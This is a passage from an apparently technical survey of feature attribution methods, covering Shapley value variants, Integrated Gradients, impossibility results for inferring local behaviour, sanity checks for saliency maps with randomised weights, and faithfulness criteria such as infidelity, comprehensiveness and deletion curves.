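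The axioms are also less reassuring when they hold for v but not for the model. Suppose a model outputs y² and ignores x, and in the data x equals 5 only in the rare cases where y also equals 5. The output at (5, 5) is 25 and the average output is about 2.5. Learning that x = 5 reveals that y = 5, so under the conditional version x alone raises the value from 2.5 to 25. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 11.25, so half of the credit goes to x even though the model never uses it.

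Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used three of its ten features, yet the conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven. The problem is worse when every value in the input is unique in the training data. Any one feature then identifies the case, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets the whole difference from the average. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same score. This is the equal split, even though the method satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms with respect to v. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as matching helps, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as matching.

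The conditional version, however, has the advantage of averaging only over cases that occur. The baseline and marginal versions combine values from different inputs, which can produce unfamiliar inputs such as an image that is half photograph and half black pixels. The conditional version also suits readers who want to know what they can infer about the output from a feature, even if the model gets that information through another feature. When features are statistically independent, the conditional and marginal versions agree.

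Researchers have not settled on either the conditional or the marginal version of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes the marginal version as the most common in practice, because it is easier to compute.

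Some critics object to both. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which only one feature is relevant to the prediction and its SHAP score is zero. A small example shows how this can happen. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ guarantees the output whatever x₂ is. Fixing x₁ first lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1. Fixing x₂ first lowers it from 1.5 to 0.5, and then fixing x₁ raises it to 1. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets −0.5.

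The scores correctly divide the difference of −0.5, but they don't identify the feature that guarantees the output. If the reader needs to know that feature, the value function has to measure whether features guarantee the output. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* takes this approach, proposing properties that a value function should have and new functions that satisfy some or all of them.

The axioms also leave the choice of baseline to the developer, since they apply to each baseline separately. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the same age as the applicant. Age would then get a score of zero, and the explanation would focus on things the applicant can change. The axioms don't determine the scale of the output either. Kumar and Chandran (2021) report in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that explaining the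 probability, the log-odds or the final yes-or-no decision of the same model can change which feature is most important and even the sign of its score.

#### Features with values in between

Integrated Gradients also satisfies all six axioms, yet it can disagree with Shapley values for the same model and baseline. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, which covers methods that use only the outputs v(S), with each feature either present or absent. Integrated Gradients also uses the model's behavior at values in between. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms when features are continuous.

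Choosing among them requires further axioms. For example, take (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, where the output is 216. Integrated Gradients gives (180, 36) and Shapley values give (170, 46). The proportionality axiom requires credit to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. This favours Integrated Gradients, whose scores have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features. The demand monotonicity axiom requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its score. Sundararajan and Najmi combine each axiom with several others, using proportionality to single out Integrated Gradients and using demand monotonicity to single out the baseline version of Shapley values.

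Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claim that Integrated Gradients is unique, some from their own earlier work and some from Lerma and Lucas. In that earlier work, they also objected to the proof based on proportionality, because it applied a cost-sharing theorem without allowing for differences between costs and machine learning models. The 2023 paper then proves uniqueness from several other sets of axioms. The uniqueness claim is now better supported, but someone who prefers Shapley values still need not accept the extra axioms.

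*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) responds to such difficulties by keeping only one axiom from the list, additivity over models. It calls completeness and sensitivity "overly restrictive". It first chooses attributions for indicator functions, which are very simple models that output 1 inside a region and 0 outside it. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range of inputs, so additivity extends these attributions to the full model. People may find it easier to agree on attributions for such simple models, but someone still has to decide what counts as the right attribution for an indicator function.

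### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Many people use attributions to learn about counterfactual model behaviour, meaning how the output would change if a feature of the given input changed. A model with a single feature shows the danger. Let

f(x) = 3x − 2x²

and explain the output at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. Completeness leaves no choice: the attribution is f(1) − f(0) = +1. But the slope at x = 1 is 3 − 4 = −1, so raising the feature lowers the output. At x = 1.1, for example, the output is 0.88. The function f(x) = x also has an attribution of +1 at the same point, and its slope is +1. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart.

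Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output varies as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. There are two candidate answers, g₀ and g₁. For instance, the output might rise under g₀ and fall under g₁. Let F₀ be all the models under consideration that behave like g₀ in this range, and F₁ all those that behave like g₁. The user applies a decision rule h, which takes the attribution and returns the probability of answering g₁. Two numbers measure the rule:

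specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h over all models in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h over all models in F₁

Sensitivity here is the statistical term, not the axiom of that name. A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. For any rule that ignores the attribution, the two sum to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering g₁ gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

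The theorem covers any method that is complete and "linear". Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, whenever the model's features do not interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), the score of feature j is the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. This differs from additivity over models, but additivity and zero for unused features together imply it, because none of the other terms uses feature j. The theorem therefore applies to any method that satisfies completeness, additivity and zero for unused features, whatever other axioms are added. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP are both complete and linear.

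The first of two assumptions is that feature j can vary continuously over an interval wider than the range in question, and that the baseline has some probability of falling in that interval but outside the range. If the baseline is the training data, a single example there is enough. The second assumption is that the class of models includes ones that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, can represent such models when g₀ and g₁ are themselves made of straight-line pieces.

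Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method and every decision rule satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So in the worst case, no way of reading the attribution is better than ignoring it.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. For example, the input could be 1, the baseline 0 and the range 0.9 to 1.1. Both models output 1 at the input, but across the range one falls with slope −1 and the other rises with slope +1. At 0.9, their outputs are therefore 1.1 and 0.9. Below 0.9, each model can follow a straight line to any output at the baseline. If both lines end at 1, both models get a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

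The general proof adjusts the line outside the range in the same way, using a model that depends only on feature j. Since both scores are zero, the rule returns g₁ with the same probability h(0) for both models. Specificity is at most 1 − h(0) and sensitivity is at most h(0), so their sum is at most 1.

Completeness is only part of the problem. Leave-one-out removal is not complete, but for a model with one feature it also gives f(x) − f(b), so it fails on the same two models. These methods fail because their scores depend on a distant baseline, while the question is about behaviour near the input. The gradient has no baseline. For any one model with a gradient at the input, it correctly shows how the output responds to small enough changes, though how small depends on the model.

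#### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case for simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the average of Xⁿ over the baseline distribution is between 1/2 and 1. They conclude that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

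For example, let n = 2 and a = 1, and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at the input is +1. The output there is 0 and the average baseline output is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64. In general, the slope and the attribution have opposite signs when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − average of Xⁿ). This interval always contains the interval from 1/2 to 2, and a falls between 1/2 and 2 about 28.6% of the time.

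Their calculation also requires the baseline to have a mean of zero, although the stated result omits this condition. With n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.9, the signs would differ less than 1% of the time. The result therefore shows that errors can be common even when the models are very simple, but a quarter is not a general error rate for SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

#### The experiments

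The theorem covers every model in a rich class, including strange ones that training might never produce. To test whether trained networks avoid the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten small networks on each dataset and explained 20 test inputs per network. For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the input with that feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and determined the right answers from the model's outputs on those copies.

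In the recourse task, the user had to decide whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the test was positive if the feature's score was above a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user had to decide whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature, and the test used the absolute value of the score. Varying the threshold showed how many true cases each method could detect at each rate of false alarms.

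SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On some tabular datasets, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better, though they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough for the gradient at one point to indicate how the network behaves nearby.

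Part of the poor result in the recourse task may come from the test itself. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance above the average. A feature with a positive coefficient and a below-average value therefore has a negative score, even though raising it would raise the output. A rule based only on the score gets this wrong, but a user who also checked whether the value was above average would get it right. This may also partly explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of averages than with a baseline of minimum values, which no feature can be below. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule to match published applications, so the experiment is fair evidence about a common way of using scores but weaker evidence about the information they contain.

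Other details favoured the local methods or made the task less realistic. The experiments used a version of LIME that suits questions about small changes, because it sampled points close to the input instead of switching features off. For images, each feature was a single pixel, though few people would ask what happens if one pixel changes, and SHAP estimated its scores by covering groups of pixels instead.

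#### Where the theorem applies

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is inaccurate, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the properties in the theorem. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from their scores. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove that some requirements conflict, but for rankings of correlated features.)

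The theorem also does not cover the question that complete attributions answer directly. The attribution of +1 for 3x − 2x² is the amount by which the output would fall if x returned to 0. The first assumption fails if the user's question covers the whole range down to a single baseline value. Shapley values such as (4, 1) also remain correct shares of a difference, however the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version of SHAP to future work, although they expect similar results for it.

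Knowing more about the model can make attributions informative again. Suppose a user knows that a model was built so that its output either always rises or always falls with feature j, whatever the other features are, but doesn't know which. If the feature is above a single baseline value, a positive score from Shapley values or Integrated Gradients means that the output rises with it. The score for 3x − 2x² is misleading because the curve rises and then falls. The theorem therefore rules out inferring local changes from the score alone, but not from the score together with facts established in some other way.

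### Asking the model directly

A user who can run the model can often answer the question without an attribution. To learn whether a 5% increase in one feature would raise the output, they can make that change and look. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a version for spurious features, where the user wants to know whether any change within a range δ would raise the output by at least ε. The user runs the model at n random points in the range and reports an effect if any output has risen. This never reports an effect that isn't there. If L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, they calculate that the chance of finding a real effect is at least

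1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs find the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly if several features can change together, because the random points have to fall in the right part of every range at once. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would find more than 90% of effects.

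These figures are optimistic because they assume that the effect peaks far enough inside the range for the output to have risen on both sides of the peak. If the output is highest at the end of the range, only half as much of the range shows an effect. One feature would then need 11 random runs to reach 90%, and ten features would need more than 20 million. Checking the ends of the range deliberately would help, but a model could still respond to a combination that nobody tried. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the number of runs grows exponentially however the user chooses the inputs, unless the user knows more about the model.

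Direct querying therefore works best for a precise question about one or a few features. A single run of the model can show a loan applicant whether a lower balance would have changed the decision, provided the lender specifies how much lower. A developer who wants to know which of 10,000 pixels matter, in any combination, cannot test every combination. Several existing methods search for influential groups of pixels more efficiently, and Bilodeau and colleagues consider them better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients for many tasks. But nobody had established mathematically when those searches are reliable.

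## Checking that the explanation depends on the trained model

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. If a heat map stays the same after a developer replaces the learned weights with random numbers, the map can't help them find out what training did. Unlike direct querying, this check doesn't require a precise question about particular features, so a developer can run it on an attribution method before relying on the method.

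### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the idea into two tests for image classifiers. In the first, the tester computes an attribution for an image, replaces the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random values, computes the attribution again for the same image and label, and compares the two. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in three ways: all at once, layer by layer from the output to the input, and in one layer at a time with the others left intact. Working from the output shows how much of the network must be randomised before the attribution changes, while randomising single layers shows which layers the attribution depends on.

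In the second test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only do this by memorising the training images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. If a heat map of a CT scan looked the same for a network trained on the real diagnoses and one trained on shuffled diagnoses, the heat map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

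Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two attributions in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels' scores, with or without their signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the attributions as images, patch by patch, and equals 1 when they are identical. Another measure compares the directions of their edges. The largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier whose weights they replaced in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

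| Method | How it computes scores | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the output | Large change |
| GradCAM | Coarse map built from gradients at the last convolutional layer | Large change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Almost none |
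| Integrated Gradients | Gradient accumulated from the baseline, times the change in the feature | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether one keeps the signs of the scores. In a linear model with a baseline of zeros, each score is the weight times the feature. For the input (0, 1, 10), weights of (2, 1, −1) give scores of (0, 1, −10), and random weights of (−1, −2, 1.5) give (0, −2, 15). The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if one ignores the signs and −1 if one keeps them. In Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the outline of a bird remained visible for several more stages. A user who looks only at the sizes of the scores therefore sees mostly the input.

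### Why a map of edges looks right

The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a very small network. It slides a 3 × 3 grid of weights w over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU unit and adds everything up. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the weights in w that connect it to active units:

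∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ wₖₗ × (1 if the unit at (i + k, j + l) is active, otherwise 0)

where k and l run over −1, 0 and 1. In an evenly coloured region, the nine nearby units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are active and some are not, and the gradient changes. The edges therefore show up even if w is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

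A reader who sees the outline of a bird beside the label "bird" will probably find the explanation convincing, since a person would look at the bird too. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. The map is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it would look equally plausible for a network that had learned nothing. It may still reflect the network's architecture, because the sliding grid produces the edges, but few users want an explanation of the architecture.

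### Fresh noise passes

Dependence on the weights is necessary for a faithful explanation of a trained network, but similarity scores are a weak test of it. Consider a method that ignores the network and draws a new random number for every pixel each time it runs. Its second map has nothing in common with its first, so it passes. (A method that reused the same random numbers would fail.)

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise gets close to the best possible result when the measure is SSIM. For a patch with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂ between the two maps,

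SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁) × (2σ₁₂ + c₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. If the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the lowest value comes from a covariance of zero, which is what independent noise has on average. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With the usual c₂ of 0.0009, a covariance of zero gives an SSIM of about 0.005.

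Adding some noise to a method's attributions also improves its result on this test. Suppose the attributions before and after randomisation have an ordinary correlation of 0.6. Adding independent noise to each set, with the same variance as the scores, doubles both variances and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the correlation falls to 0.3. The method now looks more sensitive to the weights, although the noise has nothing to do with them. This effect may explain part of the gradient's good result in the table, because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically between nearby inputs that they resemble noise. In the published version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warn that developers who tune a method to do well on this test may end up selecting a noisier one.

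### Networks that stay partly the same

A faithful method can also do badly because randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g the upper part, then a pixel that does not affect φ cannot affect f, whatever weights g has. A faithful attribution should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after g is randomised, which makes the two maps more alike.

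Binder and colleagues identify two further reasons for similarity. Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in ResNet-34, which has them, the network's scores for 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores. In ReLU networks without skip connections, the strongest signals from the lower layers tend to dominate even under random weights. For example, one of two equally large groups of signals might be five times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the weak group contributes at least as much only about 6% of the time, according to the researchers' formula.

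Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that replaces the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measures how far the output falls. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the blurring test, although it had done worse than both under random weights. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer, also did much better than those two methods on the blurring test. Neither test is a perfect standard. Blurring can create unfamiliar inputs, but it tests the trained network that people will use rather than a partly randomised one that nobody would deploy. They conclude that the similarity score can indicate whether randomisation affects an explanation but can't rank the methods that pass.

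### Results depend on the images and the network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some methods failed the check because of the test images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else to highlight, so correct heat maps for a trained network and for one with random weights may both highlight the digit. Similar maps would then be weak evidence that the method is flawed.

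In their causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. They therefore compare a random network M′ with networks trained on several tasks that could have produced the same image x:

effect on x = Σ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] × P(t | x)

Here S is the heat map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and the sum runs over the tasks. The original test uses only the ordinary task for each dataset.

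Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere a random one would not:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both were 99% accurate.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. It was about 77% accurate.

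On these tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both produced maps that looked clearly different for trained and random networks. In the paired photographs, for example, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's highlighted both pictures. Both methods therefore passed, and Yona and Greenfeld suggest the condition may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

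Their evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues warned about. It does refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the trained weights altogether, but it doesn't make the method useful for ordinary photographs of single objects. A developer who had forgotten to load the trained weights might see almost the same map as one who had loaded them, even if both maps were correct.

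Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied four attribution methods to three networks that locate objects in images. They found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the method, though they used only 15 images for the weight test. One network, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to set to zero and behaves like the plain gradient. In another, Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even though it had moved across the image. A developer should therefore run the test on the network and the kind of images they intend to explain.

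### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix several of these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). They kept the signs of the scores for methods where signs carry meaning, and divided each map by the square root of its average squared score. The original test rescaled each map by its minimum and maximum, which lets one extreme pixel change the whole map.

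They also randomised layers from the input upwards, which destroys the lower part φ first. In two networks trained on ImageNet, randomising one layer from either end reduced accuracy to chance. Similarity dropped faster when they started from the input, and the methods differed less. Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, was now sensitive to them. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

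Their first new version, Smooth MPRT (for model parameter randomisation test), reduces the advantage that noise gives a method. It averages attributions over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and random networks. Similarity rose considerably for gradient-based methods but hardly at all for Guided Backpropagation, as expected if noise had been improving the gradient's score. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in the other, so this kind of noise accounts for a small part of the gap.

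The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins, calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative rise after all the weights become random:

q = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of pixels in each bin. Suppose a trained network's map has 80% of its pixels in one bin and 20% in another, so its entropy is 0.50. If random weights spread the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and q is about 1.8. If the map is instead fresh noise each time, its entropy stays roughly the same and q is close to zero.

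This closes the most obvious loophole, but a histogram does not record where the scores are. If random weights moved every high score from the bird to the sky without changing the values, q would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely. In some experimental settings, GradCAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked slightly below random attributions. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, contrary to the 2018 findings, and no method was consistently best. All the methods changed to some degree with the weights, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that they all pass the yes-or-no test.

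They compared the tests by checking whether each one gave stable results after minor changes to the images or weights and different results after disruptive changes. One of the two new versions scored highest in all 16 settings. But the best score was 0.74 out of 1, and in one setting the three tests were within 0.002 of each other. The new versions are somewhat more reliable, but they are still not a good way to choose between methods.

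### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses random networks differently. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The paper argues that explanations of neural networks need a comparable control.

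The proposed control is a statistical test. A researcher chooses a number T that measures how well an explanation works, calculates it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on B random networks of the same design. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive much more accurately than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. The words in a review already carry much of the information, and random layers preserve some of it.

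Randomising every weight is only one option. The paper lists several others, each of which controls for something different:

| Null | What it preserves | What a result that beats it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Training |
| Some blocks random | Learned weights elsewhere | Training of those blocks |
| Internal activity rotated at random | Distances and angles between activity patterns | The particular directions in which the network stores information |
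| Partly trained network | What the network learned early | Later training |
| Shuffled labels | Inputs and, after retraining, the ability to memorise | The real link between inputs and labels |

For attributions, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing features. Fresh noise would then rarely pass, since it is unrelated to those effects in any network. But a perfect method wouldn't pass either, because a random network is still a function that one can explain correctly. For example, leave-one-out scores exactly match the effects of removing single features in every network, trained or random, so T and p are both always 1.

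The null is more useful for testing a claim about what training did. Suppose a developer says a classifier has learned to rely on birds, because 70% of the total attribution falls inside the bird's outline. If random networks of the same design also give about 70%, the figure comes from the picture and the architecture, and the developer has no evidence for the claim.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* nevertheless calls removing such false discoveries "a low bar", because an explanation can fail in four ways. Estimation error is variation due to limited data or random choices, such as the samples that SHAP software draws. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a linear LIME model does near a strong interaction. A measurement can also be mismatched with the claim it is used to support, as when someone reads a Shapley value as the effect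 of removing a feature. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Ordinary statistical methods address estimation error, and null networks can expose many mismatches, but neither resolves non-identifiability.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network in which two internal units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Explaining the output by the first unit, the second or both reproduces it perfectly, and all three explanations would do equally well against random networks. Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't help, because the two units are interchangeable. But switching on one unit by hand while the input is off turns the output on, which an explanation naming only the other unit would not predict. Repeating the experiment on the other unit leaves only the explanation that names both.

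## Checking an explanation by removing or altering features

An attribution that depends on the trained weights can still contain the wrong numbers. To check them, a tester keeps the model fixed, changes the input and compares the new output with what the explanation implies. In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, removing a feature means setting it to 0. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 5, removing x₂ lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 5.

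Many criteria use comparisons like these. Shanklin and colleagues group them by what they test: whether the scores predict changes in the output, whether the output depends on the chosen features, or whether the chosen features alone support the output.

### Predicting changes in the output

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a criterion called infidelity. It is the average squared error of an attribution's predictions:

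infidelity = average of [ Σ aᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. A lower result is better. The scores aᵢ are effects per unit of change. In the worked example, each feature is one unit from its baseline, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' scores.

| Removed | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by (5, 2) | Fall predicted by (4, 1) |
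|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If the tester removes only one feature at a time, the leave-one-out attribution (5, 2) has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley attribution (4, 1) has an infidelity of 1. If the three possible removals (either feature alone, or both) are equally likely, the infidelities are 4/3 for (5, 2) and 2/3 for (4, 1). The Shapley attribution has the lower infidelity whenever more than a fifth of the tests remove both features. When the three removals are equally likely, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is (13/3, 4/3), at 4/9, and none of the standard methods would produce it.

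Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of changes. The gradient is optimal for very small changes to one feature at a time, and leave-one-out is optimal for removing one feature at a time. If the only change is to remove everything, any attribution whose total equals the resulting fall in the output is optimal, even (0, 5) in the worked example. Shapley values are optimal for a particular weighting over sets of features, which puts so much weight on removing everything that the attribution's total must equal that fall exactly. In the worked example, (4, 1) has the smallest error on single removals among all attributions that sum to 5.

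Low infidelity therefore means little unless the tester also reports which changes they made. Someone who wants to know the effect of correcting one entry in a loan application should test single changes, because a good average over large groups of entries would not reassure them. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches rather than scattered pixels, because the pixels around a removed pixel still carry most of the same information.

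Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation in place of the squared error. The tester repeatedly picks a random set S of features, always of the same size, and computes

faithfulness correlation = correlation between f(x) − f(x without S) and the sum of aᵢ over S

Adding the same number to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, because all the sets are the same size. The criterion therefore can't distinguish the attributions (5, 2), (4, 1) and (1, −2), although the negative score in the last one wrongly implies that removing x₂ would raise the output. A high correlation is evidence about which features matter more than others, but not about how much any feature matters or in which direction.

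### Dependence on the chosen features, and support from them

For rationales, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text tasks in which people have marked the supporting passages, introduced two criteria. For a rationale R,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

where f is the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness is good, since it means that the prediction depends on the selected words. The name of the other criterion is confusing, because a low sufficiency score is the good result: the selected words alone keep the probability high. To apply either criterion to an attribution, testers usually take the k highest-scoring features as the rationale.

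In the two-feature model, the rationale {x₁} has a comprehensiveness of 5 and a sufficiency of 2, while {x₂} has 2 and 5, so both criteria favor x₁. The criteria can disagree when evidence repeats, as in the film review with two sentences of praise. A rationale with one of those sentences has a sufficiency near 0, which is good, but also a comprehensiveness near 0, which is poor. Both scores are correct, because the model's output barely changes whether that sentence is the only one kept or the only one removed.

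Results for a single k may depend on where the tester draws the line, so deletion and insertion curves use every k. The tester ranks the features by score and lets S(k) be the top k. A deletion curve starts from the full input and removes the features in order of rank. An insertion curve starts from the baseline, or from a blurred copy of an image, and restores them in the same order. To get one number, the tester averages over the curve:

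deletion = average over k of [ f(x) − f(x without S(k)) ]

insertion = average over k of f(x with only S(k))

A higher score is better on both measures as written here, though some software reports the average output during deletion, for which lower is better. If x₁ comes first, the output is 5, 0, 0 during deletion and 0, 3, 5 during insertion. If x₂ comes first, the sequences are 5, 3, 0 and 0, 0, 5, so the ranking with x₁ first scores better on both measures.

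The attributions (5, 2), (4, 1) and (1000, 1) rank the two features in the same order, so comprehensiveness, sufficiency and both curves give them identical results. Anyone who plans to interpret the attribution values, and not just their order, needs a criterion that depends on those values.

### How often the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues used the earlier example, with four features and an output of 20, as part of a proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The full results are below, with infidelity measured on single removals and the top two features used as the rationale.

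| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Any two of the criteria rank at least one pair of attributions in the table in opposite orders. The model is fairly ordinary, since switching on a feature never lowers its output. Dividing everything by 20 turns the outputs into probabilities without changing any ranking. The example proves that the criteria can disagree, but not how often they do in practice.

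Experiments on language models contain similar cases. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested attribution methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They removed a token by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, with zeros. Their "disruption" score is the probability of the correct next token after removing the top-ranked tokens, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so lower is better. Their "recovery" score is the same probability after removing all tokens except the top-ranked ones, so higher is better. Attention rollout, which ranks tokens by combining the model's attention weights across layers, scored 85.3 for disruption on film reviews, slightly worse than the 84.4 of a random ranking. But it scored 92.5 for recovery, compared with 85.9 for the random ranking, and did better than nearly every other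 method.

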